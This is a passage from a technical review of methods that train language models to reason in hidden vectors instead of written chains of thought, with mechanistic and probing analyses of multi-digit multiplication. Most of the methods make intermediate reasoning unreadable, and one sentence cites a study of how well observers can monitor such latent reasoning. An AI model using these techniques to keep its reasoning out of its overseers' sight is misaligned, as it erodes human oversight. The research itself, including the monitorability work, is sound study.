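The first term pulls the right component towards the teacher's state, and the second trains the emulator to predict which token the teacher would write there. The choices at successive layers also have to agree, since a chain that begins with 30 should go on to add 25, so an extra recurrent network passes the component chosen at each layer up to the next layer.

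When the system answers a question, it should commit to the most likely component. Simply picking that component would block the gradients that the third training step needs, so Deng and colleagues raise each probability to the 20th power and rescale. With two components at 60% and 40%, the first then rises to more than 99.9%. Two equally likely components would still blend equally.

On word problems the mixture raised GPT-2 Small's validation accuracy from 11.2% to 20.2%. It played no part in the multiplication experiments.

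### What joint training does to the readable steps

The labels make the emulator's predictions readable. When the spacing covers every token of the chain, the most likely component at each layer corresponds to one token, and the 24 layers of GPT-2 Medium together give a chain of equations. These chains resemble the teacher's in the first two steps. For a problem whose written steps are 10 × 2 = 20 and 10 + 20 = 30, the emulator's components give exactly those equations. For one with the steps 4 × 2 = 8, 8 × 4 = 32 and 40 − 32 = 8, the first two equations are correct, with the factors of the second swapped, but the third is nonsense.

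After joint training, the components correspond to strings of unrelated words and fragments, such as "rewrite", "Greek" and "victimized". During the same training, validation accuracy rises from 11.2% to 21.9%. When Deng and colleagues kept the emulator fixed and trained only the student, accuracy was 13.0%, so most of the gain depends on letting the emulator move away from the teacher's steps.

The strings are also nearly the same from one problem to the next. Even when the numbers are quite different, the strings all begin with "rewrite" and share much of what follows. The most likely component therefore carries almost no information about the particular problem, so whatever the system computes must be in the rest of the distribution or in the emulator's state $\mathbf{e}_l$, which also shapes each vector. The vectors may still hold partial results in another form. This result comes only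 from word problems, because the multiplication models had no labelled components to read.

### Results on multiplication, beside stepwise deletion

| Model | Training | 4×4 | 5×5 | Speed on 5×5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Small (12 layers) | No CoT | 0.29 | 0.01 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Small | Hidden-state distillation | 0.97 | 0.10 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 Small | Stepwise internalization | 1.00 | 0.95 | 1.00 |
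| GPT-2 Small | Explicit CoT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |
| GPT-2 Medium (24 layers) | No CoT | 0.76 | 0.02 | 1.00 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Hidden-state distillation | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| GPT-2 Medium | Explicit CoT | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.14 |

Distillation raises GPT-2 Medium's accuracy on 5×5 products from 2% to 96%. GPT-2 Small matches it on 4×4 products but reaches only 10% on 5×5. Deng and colleagues suggest that the method needs enough layers for the intermediate work. That fits the design, since GPT-2 Small has 12 vectors to represent 75 tokens of working and GPT-2 Medium has 24. But GPT-2 Medium also has more weights in each layer, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of depth.

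Stepwise deletion succeeds on 5×5 with the same 12 layers and the same training data, so the way distillation used GPT-2 Small's layers held it back. Deng, Choi and Shieber point to the position of the vectors. Distillation packs the whole chain into a single column of states at the end of the question, one vector per layer. Stepwise deletion lets the model spread the work over every position of the question and needs no separate teacher.

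The emulator also slows the joined system to about 0.7 of the speed of a model that answers directly, while the stepwise model is as fast as the direct model. Deng and colleagues say that the emulator could in theory run in parallel with the student, though it didn't in their experiments. That seems right, since the student doesn't need the emulator's vector for layer *l* until it reaches that layer.

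Tsilivis and colleagues' definition of internalization requires the fast and slow versions to belong to the same class of models. Deng and colleagues' student is joined to an emulator with a recurrent network between its layers, so it belongs to a different class from the teacher. Under this definition, they distilled the chain of thought but did not internalize it. The stepwise model does qualify, at least in the looser, approximate sense.

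One advantage of distillation is that it takes three steps regardless of the chain's length, while deletion takes longer with every added token. However, a longer chain has to fit into the same number of vectors.

### One model as teacher and student

*CODI* (Shen, Yan and colleagues, 2025) drops the emulator and the separate teacher, and trains one model on two tasks at once. In the teacher task, the model learns to write the steps and the answer to a question. In the student task, it receives the same question and produces six latent vectors, then writes the answer. Like Coconut, it feeds each vector back in as input, after a small network has transformed it.

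A third loss ties the tasks together at one position. Both versions end with the prompt "The answer is:", and the colon is the last token before the answer. In the teacher task the colon's hidden state has gathered what the model needs from the written steps. Training pushes the student task's state at the colon towards it, in every layer, with an L1 loss (a sum of absolute differences):

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{KD}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{l=1}^{M} \left| \mathrm{sg}[\mathbf{h}^l_{\mathrm{teacher}}] - \mathbf{h}^l_{\mathrm{student}} \right|.$$

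*M* is the number of layers. The operator sg stops the gradient, so this loss only moves the student's state towards the teacher's. The total loss is a weighted sum of this term and the ordinary next-token losses of the two tasks.

Shen and colleagues justify the choice of a single token with an approximate derivation. If one drops the softmax, which makes attention weights add up to one, the attention output at the colon is the sum of what it would be without the steps and a term that depends on the steps. The steps then shift the colon's hidden state, and a student can learn that shift. In a real transformer, the softmax makes each token's weight depend on all the others, so the derivation supports the choice but doesn't prove it.

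Matching the teacher's hidden state only at the colon probably also reduces the problem of two routes. By that point, 30 + 25 and 25 + 30 have both led to 55, so the two states should be much closer than they were at the first step.

In ablations with GPT-2 on word problems, the full method scored 43.7%. Without the L1 loss, accuracy fell to 24.5%, although the model still wrote good chains of thought when asked to. It had learned two separate skills, and the latent vectors didn't benefit from the written steps. With a separate teacher, trained beforehand and then frozen, accuracy was 27.1%. Shen and colleagues explain that a fully trained teacher is too hard a target for an untrained student at the outset, and that two different models represent things differently. When the student also learned to write the steps, accuracy recovered to 42.2% with the frozen teacher still in place. Nearly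 all the benefit of sharing one model therefore seems to come from the student's practice at writing out the steps, with the shared weights themselves adding only about 1.5 percentage points.

Shen and colleagues leave the last written step out of the training chains because in a word problem it usually contains the answer, as when a chain ends in 6 × 4 = 24 and the answer is 24. If the chain includes that step, the teacher's state at the colon can copy the 24, and the student learns to match a state produced by copying when it has no written step to copy from. In another ablation, putting the last step back cut accuracy to 31.7%.

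CODI does not answer in a single forward pass, because it first computes six latent CoT vectors one after another. These vectors and two marker tokens take up eight positions between the question and the answer. On an A100 GPU, GPT-2 took 0.062 seconds per problem with CODI, compared with 0.035 seconds for a direct answer and 0.17 seconds for written steps. CODI's accuracy on GPT-2 is close to that of explicit CoT, which shows what a short chain of unwritten steps can do but is little evidence of how much reasoning fits into one pass.

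### Tying each latent vector to a written step

In CODI the gradient reaches the first latent vector only through the later ones, from a loss at least six positions away. Shen and colleagues list this among their method's limitations and expect it to get worse with longer chains. Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *SIM-CoT*, give each latent vector its own target. During training they add a decoder, a second language model with the same architecture. It receives the *k*-th latent vector $\mathbf{z}_k$ and nothing else from the main model, and it must write the *k*-th step of the chain, token by token. If that step has tokens $y_{k,1}, y_{k,2}, \dots$, the added loss is

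$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{step}} = -\sum_{k}\sum_{t} \log p_\phi(y_{k,t} \mid \mathbf{z}_k, y_{k,<t}),$$

with φ for the decoder's weights. The gradient runs back through the decoder into the latent vector and on into the main model. To keep this loss low, $\mathbf{z}_k$ has to contain enough to reconstruct its step. After training Wei and colleagues discard the decoder, so the finished model runs just as fast as it would without one. It still needs one forward pass for each latent position and, like CODI, reasons by latent CoT.

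This loss compares text with text and no longer requires two hidden states to match. When a step has two valid wordings, the decoder can give each half the probability, so the latent vector doesn't have to be a meaningless midpoint between them. The 2023 mixture served the same purpose with labelled components.

The decoder also keeps Coconut's latent vectors from growing alike. In a healthy run with five latent vectors, the average distance between them was 28.3, compared with 4.2 in a failed run and 32.8 with the decoder. The vectors in the failed run still encoded numbers but had lost nearly all trace of the operators, so a model might encode 12 and 3 but not whether to multiply or add them. On Llama 3.2 with 1 billion weights, a decoder of the same size raised accuracy on word problems by 3.4 points, while decoders with 3 and 8 billion weights lowered it by more than two. Wei and colleagues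 suspect that models of different sizes represent things too differently to share a vector easily.

Wei and colleagues' decoder can be added to Coconut or to CODI. In *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?*, Ferreira, Aziz and Titov (2026) use the CODI version, which adds the decoder's loss to CODI's three. They class CODI as weakly supervised and SIM-CoT as strongly supervised, and compare how well an observer can monitor each.

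### Back to matching outputs

The newest method in this line returns to context distillation and applies it to models that write thousands of tokens of reasoning before they answer. Kalwar, Palod and colleagues (2026), in *Masked Self-Distillation*, start from two copies of Qwen3, an open model that can run with or without a separate stretch of reasoning. The teacher copy writes a reasoning trace of *m* tokens. Then it receives the question and the first *k* tokens of that trace, while the student receives the question alone. The student writes a response *y*, and at each token its probabilities train towards the teacher's:

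$$\sum_{t} D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_S(\cdot \mid x, y_{<t}) \,\big\|\, \pi_T(\cdot \mid x, z_{1:k}, y_{<t})\big).$$

$D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far the student's distribution $\pi_S$ is from the teacher's distribution $\pi_T$. Snell and colleagues trained the student on the teacher's answers, but here the student trains on text it wrote itself, so training corrects the mistakes it makes. Only the teacher receives the fraction *k*/*m* of the trace, which can range from 0 to 1.

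With the whole trace hidden, a Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights reached about 92% on GSM8K using nearly 300 tokens, an eighth of the teacher's 2,300. Before training, the model already got 86% with about 260 tokens. The student leaves out the long trace but still writes a worked solution, so much of its reasoning remains in its output.

Graph colouring is a harder test because the student's output is little more than the answer. The model must assign colours to the points of a network so that no two connected points share one. With the whole trace hidden, the student wrote about 70 tokens and got 12% right, below the 29% it managed before training and far below the teacher's 92%. Kalwar and colleagues conclude that full internalization is not feasible for this task. That conclusion is too strong, because the same model solved 88.7% of the test graphs in about as few tokens when they fine-tuned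 it directly on questions and solutions. What it learned was narrow, since it got only 11% on harder graphs that need six colours, where the teacher got 45%. But on the graphs it trained for, the model could produce colourings without writing out its reasoning, and training with the distillation objective did not find the weights that do this.

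## What does a model trained this way compute inside?

A model that answers at once shows no intermediate steps, so researchers have to infer its method from its weights and hidden states. Bai and colleagues did this for the 2-layer network they had trained on 4×4 multiplication by stepwise deletion, the smallest network in which that method worked. Each layer has four attention heads, which run in parallel and can each look at different tokens. They compared this network, which gets every test product right, with the one of the same size that had trained without the steps and failed.

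### The sum behind each digit

Number the digits of each operand from the lowest. In 8331 × 5015, the first number has $a_0 = 1$, $a_1 = 3$, $a_2 = 3$, $a_3 = 8$ and the second has $b_0 = 5$, $b_1 = 1$, $b_2 = 0$, $b_3 = 5$. The product has digits $c_0$ to $c_7$. As in long multiplication, $a_i b_j$ belongs to column $i + j$, and each column also receives a carry from the one below it:

$$s_k = \sum_{i+j=k} a_i b_j, \qquad \hat c_k = s_k + r_{k-1}, \qquad c_k = \hat c_k \bmod 10, \qquad r_k = \left\lfloor \frac{\hat c_k}{10} \right\rfloor,$$

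with no carry into the lowest column ($r_{-1} = 0$). Here $s_k$ is the sum of the column's own products, $\hat c_k$ is the column total including the carry, $c_k$ is the last digit of that total, and $r_k$ is what remains to carry upward. For 8331 × 5015 the columns are:

| *k* | Products in the column | $s_k$ | Carry in | $\hat c_k$ | Digit $c_k$ | Carry out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1×5 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 5 | 0 |
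| 1 | 1×1 + 3×5 | 16 | 0 | 16 | 6 | 1 |
| 2 | 1×0 + 3×1 + 3×5 | 18 | 1 | 19 | 9 | 1 |
| 3 | 1×5 + 3×0 + 3×1 + 8×5 | 48 | 1 | 49 | 9 | 4 |
| 4 | 3×5 + 3×0 + 8×1 | 23 | 4 | 27 | 7 | 2 |
| 5 | 3×5 + 8×0 | 15 | 2 | 17 | 7 | 1 |
| 6 | 8×5 | 40 | 1 | 41 | 1 | 4 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 4 | 4 | 4 | 0 |

Read from the bottom up, the digits give 41,779,965. The column total $\hat c_k$ is convenient to look for inside a model because it determines both the digit and the next carry. It also depends on many inputs. For example, the total for column 3 depends on the four products in its own column and, through the carry, the six in the lower-numbered columns.

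These column totals don't appear in the written steps the model trained on, which multiply row by row. If the finished model uses $\hat c_k$, it organizes the multiplication differently from its training text.

### Looking for the column total

Bai and colleagues first swapped one operand digit for a random one and measured how much the model's score for each output digit changed, using 1,000 problems for every pair of input and output positions. In the product 8331 × 5015, changing 8331 to 8332 raises the result from 41,779,965 to 41,784,980. The units, tens and thousands digits change, and so does the ten-thousands digit, but only because of a larger carry. A model that multiplies correctly has to reproduce such long-range effects.

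In the stepwise model, the operand digits had the influence they should have on the answer. In the directly trained model, the early operand digits lacked the influence they should have on the middle digits of the answer, which the model never learned. The test is causal because it changes the input and observes the effect on the output. But the stepwise model was almost certain to pass, because a network that gets every product right must respond to every digit that matters. The test is more useful on the directly trained model, where it shows which influences are missing. It doesn't show what happens between input and output in either model.

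They used a probe for this, a small predictor trained to read a chosen quantity from hidden states. For each column from 2 to 6, they trained a single vector $\mathbf{w}_k$ so that its product with the hidden state would match $\hat c_k$. They took the hidden state from the second layer, after the attention block and before the feed-forward block. The error was much smaller in the stepwise model than in the directly trained one. At that point in the stepwise model, a weighted sum of the hidden state's entries comes close to the column total, which can be as high as 350.

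A successful probe does not prove that the model uses what the probe reads. In *Represented Is Not Computed*, Darade and Thorat (2026) trained small transformers to output the digit at position *D* of a number *N* written in base *B*. The textbook method divides *N* by $B^D$, rounds down and takes the remainder on division by *B*. Their models were 99.83% accurate, and a probe at the token holding *D* could read the quotient $N/B^D$ with an $R^2$ (the share of variance explained) of 0.96. They then replaced what the answer positions read from that token with what those positions would have read in another problem. When the other problem differed only in *N* or only in *B*, the answer never changed. When it differed only in *D*, the answer switched to the other problem's answer 99.84% of the time. So the answer positions used *D* from this token and not the quotient, which was partly readable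 there even before training.

Bai and colleagues report no intervention of this kind on $\hat c_k$. The closest substitute is *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable* (Satariyan, Cousin and Biau, 2026), which studies a different network, a 6-layer transformer trained on 4×4 multiplication without any intermediate steps. Its accuracy was 89% with a space token between digits and 1% without. The model predicts each answer digit from the space just before it. The hidden states at that space lie on a ring, and the angle gives the carry into that digit's column.

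To test whether the model uses the carry, they paired problems with the same column sum $s_3$ (nearly always an exact match) but different carries, 5 in one and 10 in the other. They copied the hidden state at the space before digit 3 from the first problem into the run on the second. This changed the digit to the one implied by the other carry in 46% of cases when they copied the state after the third layer, 67% after the fourth and 84% after the fifth. Since the column sums match, the swap can't distinguish a stored carry from a stored total $\hat c_3$, as Satariyan and colleagues point out. Either way, the network uses a quantity from the column arithmetic that training did not supervise. For columns 4 to 6, swapping the state only at the space before the digit worked partially. The carry into column 4 first forms at the neighbouring space and later moves to the space before digit 4.

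This makes it more plausible that the probe in Bai and colleagues' model detected something the model uses. The evidence is still indirect, because it comes from a deeper network that was not trained on chains of thought.

### Storing products and fetching them later

The attention weights, which Bai and colleagues averaged over 1,000 held-out problems, suggest how the 2-layer model gathers its products. Once the model has read both numbers, each head in the first layer attends to only two digits at each position, one from each operand. The hidden state at that position then holds information about the pair. When the model later writes an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the few earlier positions that hold information about the relevant pairs.

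For the digit $c_2$, the second layer reads from these positions, among others:

| Position | Pairs gathered there by the first layer | In 8331 × 5015 |
|---|---|---|
| $b_0$ | $a_2 b_0$ | 3×5 = 15 |
| $b_2$ | $a_1 b_1$ and $a_0 b_2$ | 3×1 = 3 and 1×0 = 0 |
| $c_0$ | $a_1 b_0$ and $a_0 b_1$ | 3×5 = 15 and 1×1 = 1 |

The first three products add up to $s_2 = 18$. The last two add up to 16, which gives a carry of 1, so the total is 19 and the digit is 9. The remaining product, $a_0 b_0$, matters little for this digit, and Bai and colleagues aren't sure where the model gets that product.

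The position $c_0$ is the first digit of the answer. From there the model predicts the tens digit, which requires exactly the products $a_1 b_0$ and $a_0 b_1$. One step later it retrieves them again for the carry, reusing work it did while writing its answer. The University of Chicago's news article about the research, *Why Can't Powerful LLMs Learn Multiplication?*, compares this arrangement to a filing system.

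Attention weights show where a head reads, but not what it takes from there or whether the answer depends on it. This evidence gets its strength from matching the arithmetic. Bai and colleagues can trace a suitable tree of positions for each of the eight digits, and an accidental pattern would be unlikely to fit all of them. But the tree isn't the only possible solution. A second network, which learned the task from an extra training target instead of written steps, formed a similar tree but also had one head that attended to all the necessary digits at once.

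A tree also appears in a model trained with vanishing steps on a different kind of task. In *Transformers Provably Learn to Internalize Chain-of-Thought*, Huang and colleagues trained a 4-layer network to find the parity of 16 secret positions in a 30-bit string (whether they contain an odd or even number of ones). The written steps combine the bits in pairs, then combine the results in pairs, and so on through four levels. After training, each layer handled one level, and every position attended to exactly the two values it had to combine. The loss jumped each time training removed a level from the text but quickly fell again, and the final model was 100% accurate.

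Part of this order came from the design. To make the training possible to analyze mathematically, Huang and colleagues fixed in advance which positions each layer updates and prevented those positions from attending to their own level or higher ones. The network still had to learn which 16 bits mattered and which values to pair, but it could not spread the levels over its layers in another way. Bai and colleagues' network could, so its tree is stronger evidence of what stepwise deletion produces by itself.

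### Digits as shapes

The hidden states of Bai and colleagues' model have a regular geometry. When a first-layer head puts a share α of its attention on digit $a_i$ and the rest on $b_j$, its output (ignoring position information) is roughly

$$\alpha \mathbf{A}_i + (1-\alpha)\mathbf{B}_j,$$

where $\mathbf{A}_i$ and $\mathbf{B}_j$ are the vectors into which the head turns the two digits. Ten possible values for each digit give 100 possible outputs. Mathematicians call such a set, every point of one shape added to every point of another, a Minkowski sum. Plotted in three dimensions, the outputs form ten clusters, one for each value of the first digit, and within each cluster ten points for the second. The small pattern inside a cluster has the same shape as the large pattern of clusters because the head applies the same matrices to both digits. Only the scale differs, by the ratio of α to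 1 − α.

Bai and colleagues describe these outputs as partial products, but a weighted sum of two vectors only records which two digits are present. A nonlinear step still has to turn 3 and 5 into 15. The feed-forward blocks are the obvious place for that step, but the analysis doesn't follow the multiplication through them.

The second shape appears in the hidden states at the top of the network, from which the model predicts $c_2$. When these states are reduced to three dimensions, the ten digits sit at the corners of a pentagonal prism. The even digits form one pentagon, in the order 0, 4, 8, 2, 6, and the odd digits form a parallel one. Each digit is opposite the one that differs from it by 5 (0 opposite 5, 4 opposite 9).

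Fourier analysis, which breaks a pattern into repeating waves, explains the prism. One wave alternates between even and odd digits and separates the two pentagons. A pair of waves that repeat every five digits places the digits around each pentagon, so 0 and 5 get the same angle. These waves suit the task because they have the same values at 9, 19 and 29. They therefore drop the tens from a column total of 19, and the model only has to output a 9.

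Bai and colleagues measured the fit by approximating each set of ten values, one per digit, with a constant and waves of period ten, five and two, for a total of six functions. The median $R^2$ was 0.84 for the vectors that represent the input digits, 0.95 for the output weights of the last feed-forward block and 0.99 for the final hidden states. Fitting six functions to ten random numbers would give an expected $R^2$ of about 0.56, so the 0.84 is less striking than it looks, but the 0.99 is hard to explain by chance. They also report a perfect fit with the remaining waves added, but this is guaranteed because ten independent functions can fit any ten numbers.

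The directly trained model showed no obvious pattern in the same place, but it did eventually learn to predict $c_2$, so a network can get this digit right without a prism. Models also differ in how much they rely on such waves. In *Beyond the Readout*, Juan, Ferrando de las Morenas and colleagues (2026) looked for the directions in a model's hidden state that control its answer to a two-digit sum, by swapping the state along those directions between two problems. They found 22 directions in Google's Gemma4-12B. The 11 most wave-like recovered only 23% of the swap's effect, compared with 84% in Llama3.1-8B.

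Bai and colleagues call their reverse-engineering partial. It covers one two-layer network and one kind of problem, and the 12-layer GPT-2 models that Deng, Choi and Shieber trained may divide the computation differently.

### Chains of sums in larger models

Yu (2024), in *Do LLMs Really Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning?*, looked for intermediate steps in two much larger models. Each problem was a short chain of definitions, such as E = 8, D = E − 5, C = D + 2, B = C + 5, A = B − 1, and the model had to find A. The values in this chain are 8, 3, 5, 10 and 9, which Yu counts as five steps. Yu generated 2,000 versions in which every value was between 0 and 19 and took the hidden state at the last token before the answer. Yu then trained a separate probe for each layer and step to predict that step's value, using 1,600 versions for training and the other 400 for testing. A random guess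 would be right 5% of the time.

One model was Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, a general model with 72 billion weights and 80 layers. Yu prompted it to answer directly. Models of around 7 billion weights that hadn't been trained to internalize steps could hardly solve these problems without writing them out. The other was a Mistral model with 7 billion weights and 32 layers that Deng, Choi and Shieber had trained by stepwise internalization on grade-school word problems.

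In the prompted Qwen model, the probes found the first value and the final answer in the later layers, but almost no trace of the intermediate values when there was more than one. The answer emerged abruptly in the last layers, without the intermediate values appearing first. Yu suspects that the model relies on experience with similar problems. In the trained Mistral model, the values appeared one after another in successively higher layers, and each began to rise once the previous one had become readable. This sequence came later in longer problems: the second value started its steep rise at layer 20 in three-step problems and at layer 23 in four-step problems. In five-step problems, the fourth and fifth values had not appeared by the last layer.

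Yu also changed the format by listing the equations in reverse order or dividing every number by 10, which barely matters to someone working on paper. The table gives the percentage of direct answers that were correct.

| Model | Steps | Original | Reversed | Divided by 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral (trained) | 3 | 78.2 | 13.7 | 10.0 |
| Mistral (trained) | 4 | 31.9 | 4.7 | 15.2 |
| Mistral (trained) | 5 | 4.8 | 1.8 | 5.4 |
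| Qwen (prompted) | 3 | 99.8 | 89.0 | 90.1 |
| Qwen (prompted) | 4 | 83.2 | 41.9 | 80.5 |
| Qwen (prompted) | 5 | 65.2 | 14.9 | 59.1 |

Both models got worse when the format changed, and the one that computed the steps lost more accuracy. Mistral did no better than guessing on problems with five steps in the original order. On reversed problems the probes could read only the starting value, so the model had stopped computing the steps. When Yu let Qwen2.5 models write out their steps, all of them, including the smallest, with 1.5 billion weights, were close to 100% correct in every format.

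The first version of *LLMs Do Not Think Step-by-step In Implicit Reasoning* concluded that language models hardly compute intermediate steps when they reason implicitly. The revised version limits this conclusion to prompted models, since the model trained with stepwise internalization does compute them. Even this narrower claim rests on comparing one prompted model with one trained model, and the two also differ in size, depth and general training. Probing the same Mistral model before stepwise internalization would have isolated the effect of that training.

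A model can also get the right answer without computing the intermediate values D and C. Every equation in the published examples adds a constant to a variable or subtracts one from it, so the model can add all the signed numbers in parallel: 8 − 5 + 2 + 5 − 1 = 9. *Implicit Reasoning in Transformers is Reasoning through Shortcuts* (2025) found some evidence of such a method in leading models, which make errors when the variable is the number being subtracted, as in D = 5 − E, because this flips the signs of all earlier terms. But parallel addition can't be the whole explanation for Qwen. The order of the equations doesn't affect a sum, yet reversing them cut Qwen's five-step accuracy from 65% to 15%.

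### How far a probe at the last token can be trusted

Yu's method reads only the last token before the answer. Merin (2026), in *Copied, Mixed or Computed?*, tested what reading that position can show, starting with a digit given in the question. Merin made ten copies of a word problem that differed only in that digit, so any difference between their hidden states at the last token had to come from it. A probe trained on those differences identified the digit with an average accuracy of about 80 to 90% in three of four models, and higher in the fourth. An ordinary probe, which sees one prompt at a time, reached between 12% and 27%, and no more than 52% after 45,000 training questions. An ordinary probe can therefore miss a value that is present in the hidden state.

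That warning applies less to Yu's experiment because its prompts keep nearly the same wording throughout, and Merin's ordinary probe read the inputs with at least 96% accuracy on prompts that differed only in their numbers. The opposite error is harder to rule out. Every input that Merin varied left a trace at the last token, even an irrelevant colour word, so a probe that appears to read a computed value may be reconstructing it from copies of the inputs. In the trained Mistral model, the values became readable one after another in the order of the calculation. This is evidence against that error, because there is no reason to expect copies of the inputs to produce that order.

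Another possibility is that the prompted model stores its intermediate values at earlier tokens, where Yu didn't look. Merin checked this on two-step sums that a model had answered directly and correctly. Merin replaced the whole hidden state, in every layer, at all five positions between the first equation and the token before the answer. This almost never changed the answer to match a different intermediate value (0.2 to 0.3% of pairs), whereas replacing the hidden state at the token of an input digit changed it in 88 to 90% of pairs. The model evidently did not carry the first result forward by itself, which agrees with Yu's finding, although Merin leaves open that a weak trace of the final answer forms early.

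Ordinary models compute some steps that they never write. When Merin gave Qwen2.5-7B sentences of the form "The capital of the country where the city of X is located is", it worked out the country as an intermediate step. Replacing the part of the hidden state that encoded the country with the same part from another problem changed the answer accordingly 79 percentage points more often than a random swap did. *Opening the Black Box* (Pan, Liang and colleagues, 2026) surveys many such studies and finds the same pattern, with early layers identifying the intermediate fact and later layers using it. It also describes how often models skip this fact by using a direct association between the question and the answer. In one of the studies, removing the questions that allow this shortcut reduced performance by nearly a factor of three.

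## Why does training with vanishing steps succeed where direct training fails?

Bai and colleagues' 2-layer network learned to multiply four-digit numbers when trained with vanishing steps, but not when trained directly. The network is therefore large enough for this task, and direct training fails because it doesn't find suitable weights.

Gradient descent updates the weights in small amounts, each time in a direction that lowers the loss. It cannot reach a good solution if no path of falling loss leads there from the starting weights.

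### The middle digits never improve

Bai and colleagues tracked the loss separately for each digit of the answer, from the units digit $c_0$ to the top digit $c_7$. Under direct training, the loss on $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ dropped to near zero almost immediately, and $c_2$ followed later. The losses on $c_3$ to $c_6$ levelled off. These four digits were by then the only source of error and therefore of gradient, but further training didn't reduce their loss. Bai and colleagues call this a local optimum, though a flat curve alone doesn't rule out very slow progress.

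The model learns the outer digits first because they take little computation. The units digit depends on one product, and the tens digit on two products and a carry. The top digit is just the carry out of column 6, and the model has already written $c_6$ when it gets there. In 8331 × 5015, the leading digits give 8 × 5 = 40. Since $c_6$ is 1, the carry into column 6 must be 1 (the neighbouring digits rule out 11), so the column totals 41 and $c_7$ is 4.

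Other networks learn in a similar order. *Shattered Compositionality* (2026) describes transformers that learn products of a 50-digit and a 1-digit number from both ends at once. *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers* (Qiu, Li and colleagues, 2024) follows a one-layer network as it learns 5-digit by 1-digit products, and groups the answer digits by the calculation each required. Digits that needed only a single-digit product, with no carry, improved first. Digits that used a carry came later, and digits that both used a carry and produced one came last. Long runs of carries, as in 47134 × 9 = 424206, stayed difficult. *Explaining and Tuning Transformer-based LLMs in Arithmetic Tasks with Human Strategies* (2026) repeats this kind of analysis and also finds that the network learns each answer digit semi-independently.

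In Bai and colleagues' direct training, accuracy on single digits levelled off at about 81%, but the model got only 1% of whole answers right. These figures are hard to reconcile. A model with four perfect digits would need to average 62% on the other four, and if its errors were independent it would get about 15% of products right. The digit score may also include the fixed symbols around the answer, which are easy to learn. Direct training clearly failed either way, and a 12-layer network with eight heads per layer did no better, getting 80% of digits and 1% of products right.

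Tsilivis and colleagues found the same contrast in 4-layer transformers that simulate counters over 15 to 25 steps. With 30 random seeds per setting, training on the final state alone failed, but deleting the written states from the left often succeeded.

### A loss on the column totals

To test their diagnosis, Bai and colleagues kept the 2-layer network and the direct format but added a second term to the loss. It concerns the column total $\hat c_k$, the sum of a column's products plus the incoming carry. They took two attention heads *h* in the second layer and gave each a trainable vector $\mathbf{w}_h$ that turns the head's output at answer digit *k* into a single number, $z_k^h$. Training then minimises

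$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}} + \lambda \cdot \frac{1}{2}\sum_{h}\frac{1}{8}\sum_{k=0}^{7}\left(z_k^h - \hat c_k\right)^2,$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{LM}}$ is the ordinary next-token loss and λ sets the weight of the new term. The network reached 99% accuracy without seeing a single written chain. It again learned $c_0$, $c_1$ and $c_7$ first, then worked inward through $c_2$, $c_3$, $c_4$ and $c_6$, and learned $c_5$ last.

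A network can learn to predict 49 when it can't learn to predict the 9, probably because it can approach 49 one product at a time. In column 3 of 8331 × 5015, the products are 5, 0, 3 and 40, and a carry of 1 brings the total to 49. A head that has picked up only the 40 is already close, and the squared error shrinks as it adds the others. For the last digit, adding another product hardly lowers the loss until the network has nearly everything it needs. If it knows the carry and three of the four products, and the missing one multiplies two random digits, its best guess for the digit is right only 27% of the time, because 27 of the 100 possible products end in 0. Bai and colleagues explain the effect more generally, as a bias that steers the network towards long-range dependencies.

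The remedy works only for multiplication, as they acknowledge. It also uses knowledge that direct training lacks, since someone has to compute the column totals and supply them as targets. The experiment therefore shows that supervising an intermediate result is enough, even one that differs from the row-by-row results in the written steps.

*On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication* (2026) argues instead that the long-range dependency comes from how the computation is laid out, not from multiplication itself. With a layout that matches the task, a model with 321 parameters can represent a rule that works for numbers of any length. But choosing that layout requires knowing how multiplication works, much as writing the extra loss does. A language model that reads digits in a row still faces the difficulty that Bai and colleagues describe.

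### Direct training that works

The title of Bai and colleagues' paper implies that transformers can't learn multiplication, which is too broad. With direct training, Deng and colleagues' GPT-2 Small reached 29% accuracy on the same 4×4 task, compared with about 1% for Bai and colleagues' network. GPT-2 Small was pretrained and had ten times as many training problems. Depth alone can't explain the gap, because a 12-layer network that Bai and colleagues trained also failed. Neither group varied pretraining and the amount of data separately, so it isn't clear how much each contributed. Larger models don't reliably do better. GPT-2 Large, with 36 layers, reached 34% on 4×4, less than half of GPT-2 Medium's score, and 1% on 5×5.

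Changing the data or the number format has worked much better. The 2-billion-weight version of MathGLM reached its 90% on 5×5 by training on progressively harder problems, using 50 million examples, about 60 times as many as Deng and colleagues used. In *Positional Description Matters for Transformers Arithmetic* (Shen, Bubeck and colleagues, 2023), a model with 100 million weights, trained on only 300,000 examples, gave direct answers that were essentially perfect up to 12 digits and still good at 15. Ordinary training in the same setting fails at four digits. The paper changed how the model represents positions, either in the network or in the way the problem is written, so the mix of easy and hard problems that Deng, Choi and Shieber credit may not have been the only factor.

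Qiu and colleagues tested the ingredients separately on 5×5 products. They began with a one-layer network trained on random problems with the answer in its usual order, then tried writing the answer lowest digit first, adding layers, and including more easy problems, in which the second number has only one digit that isn't fixed at zero.

| Changes to the baseline | Accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0 |
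| Reversed answer | 0.0 |
| More easy problems | 0.0 |
| More layers | 1.6 |
| More layers, reversed answer | 8.7 |
| More layers, more easy problems | 64.9 |
| All three | 99.9 |

Deng and colleagues' directly trained GPT-2 Small already had 12 layers and reversed digits, but it got 1% on 5×5 multiplication. Its training data lacked the easy problems, such as 57257 × 00002. That problem is a single row of long multiplication, so training on it teaches the same partial product that a written chain lists as a step. With easy problems included, the training data still contains only questions and answers, but some of the questions are steps in solving others.

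Accuracy suffered with either too many or too few easy problems. It also depended on the number of layers. With reversed answers, accuracy rose from 0% with one layer to 33.6% with two, 97.4% with four and 99.9% with twelve. With the usual digit order, twelve layers reached 79.1%. According to Qiu and colleagues, training took 2,000 updates on 64 problems each, so the recipe doesn't depend on huge amounts of data.

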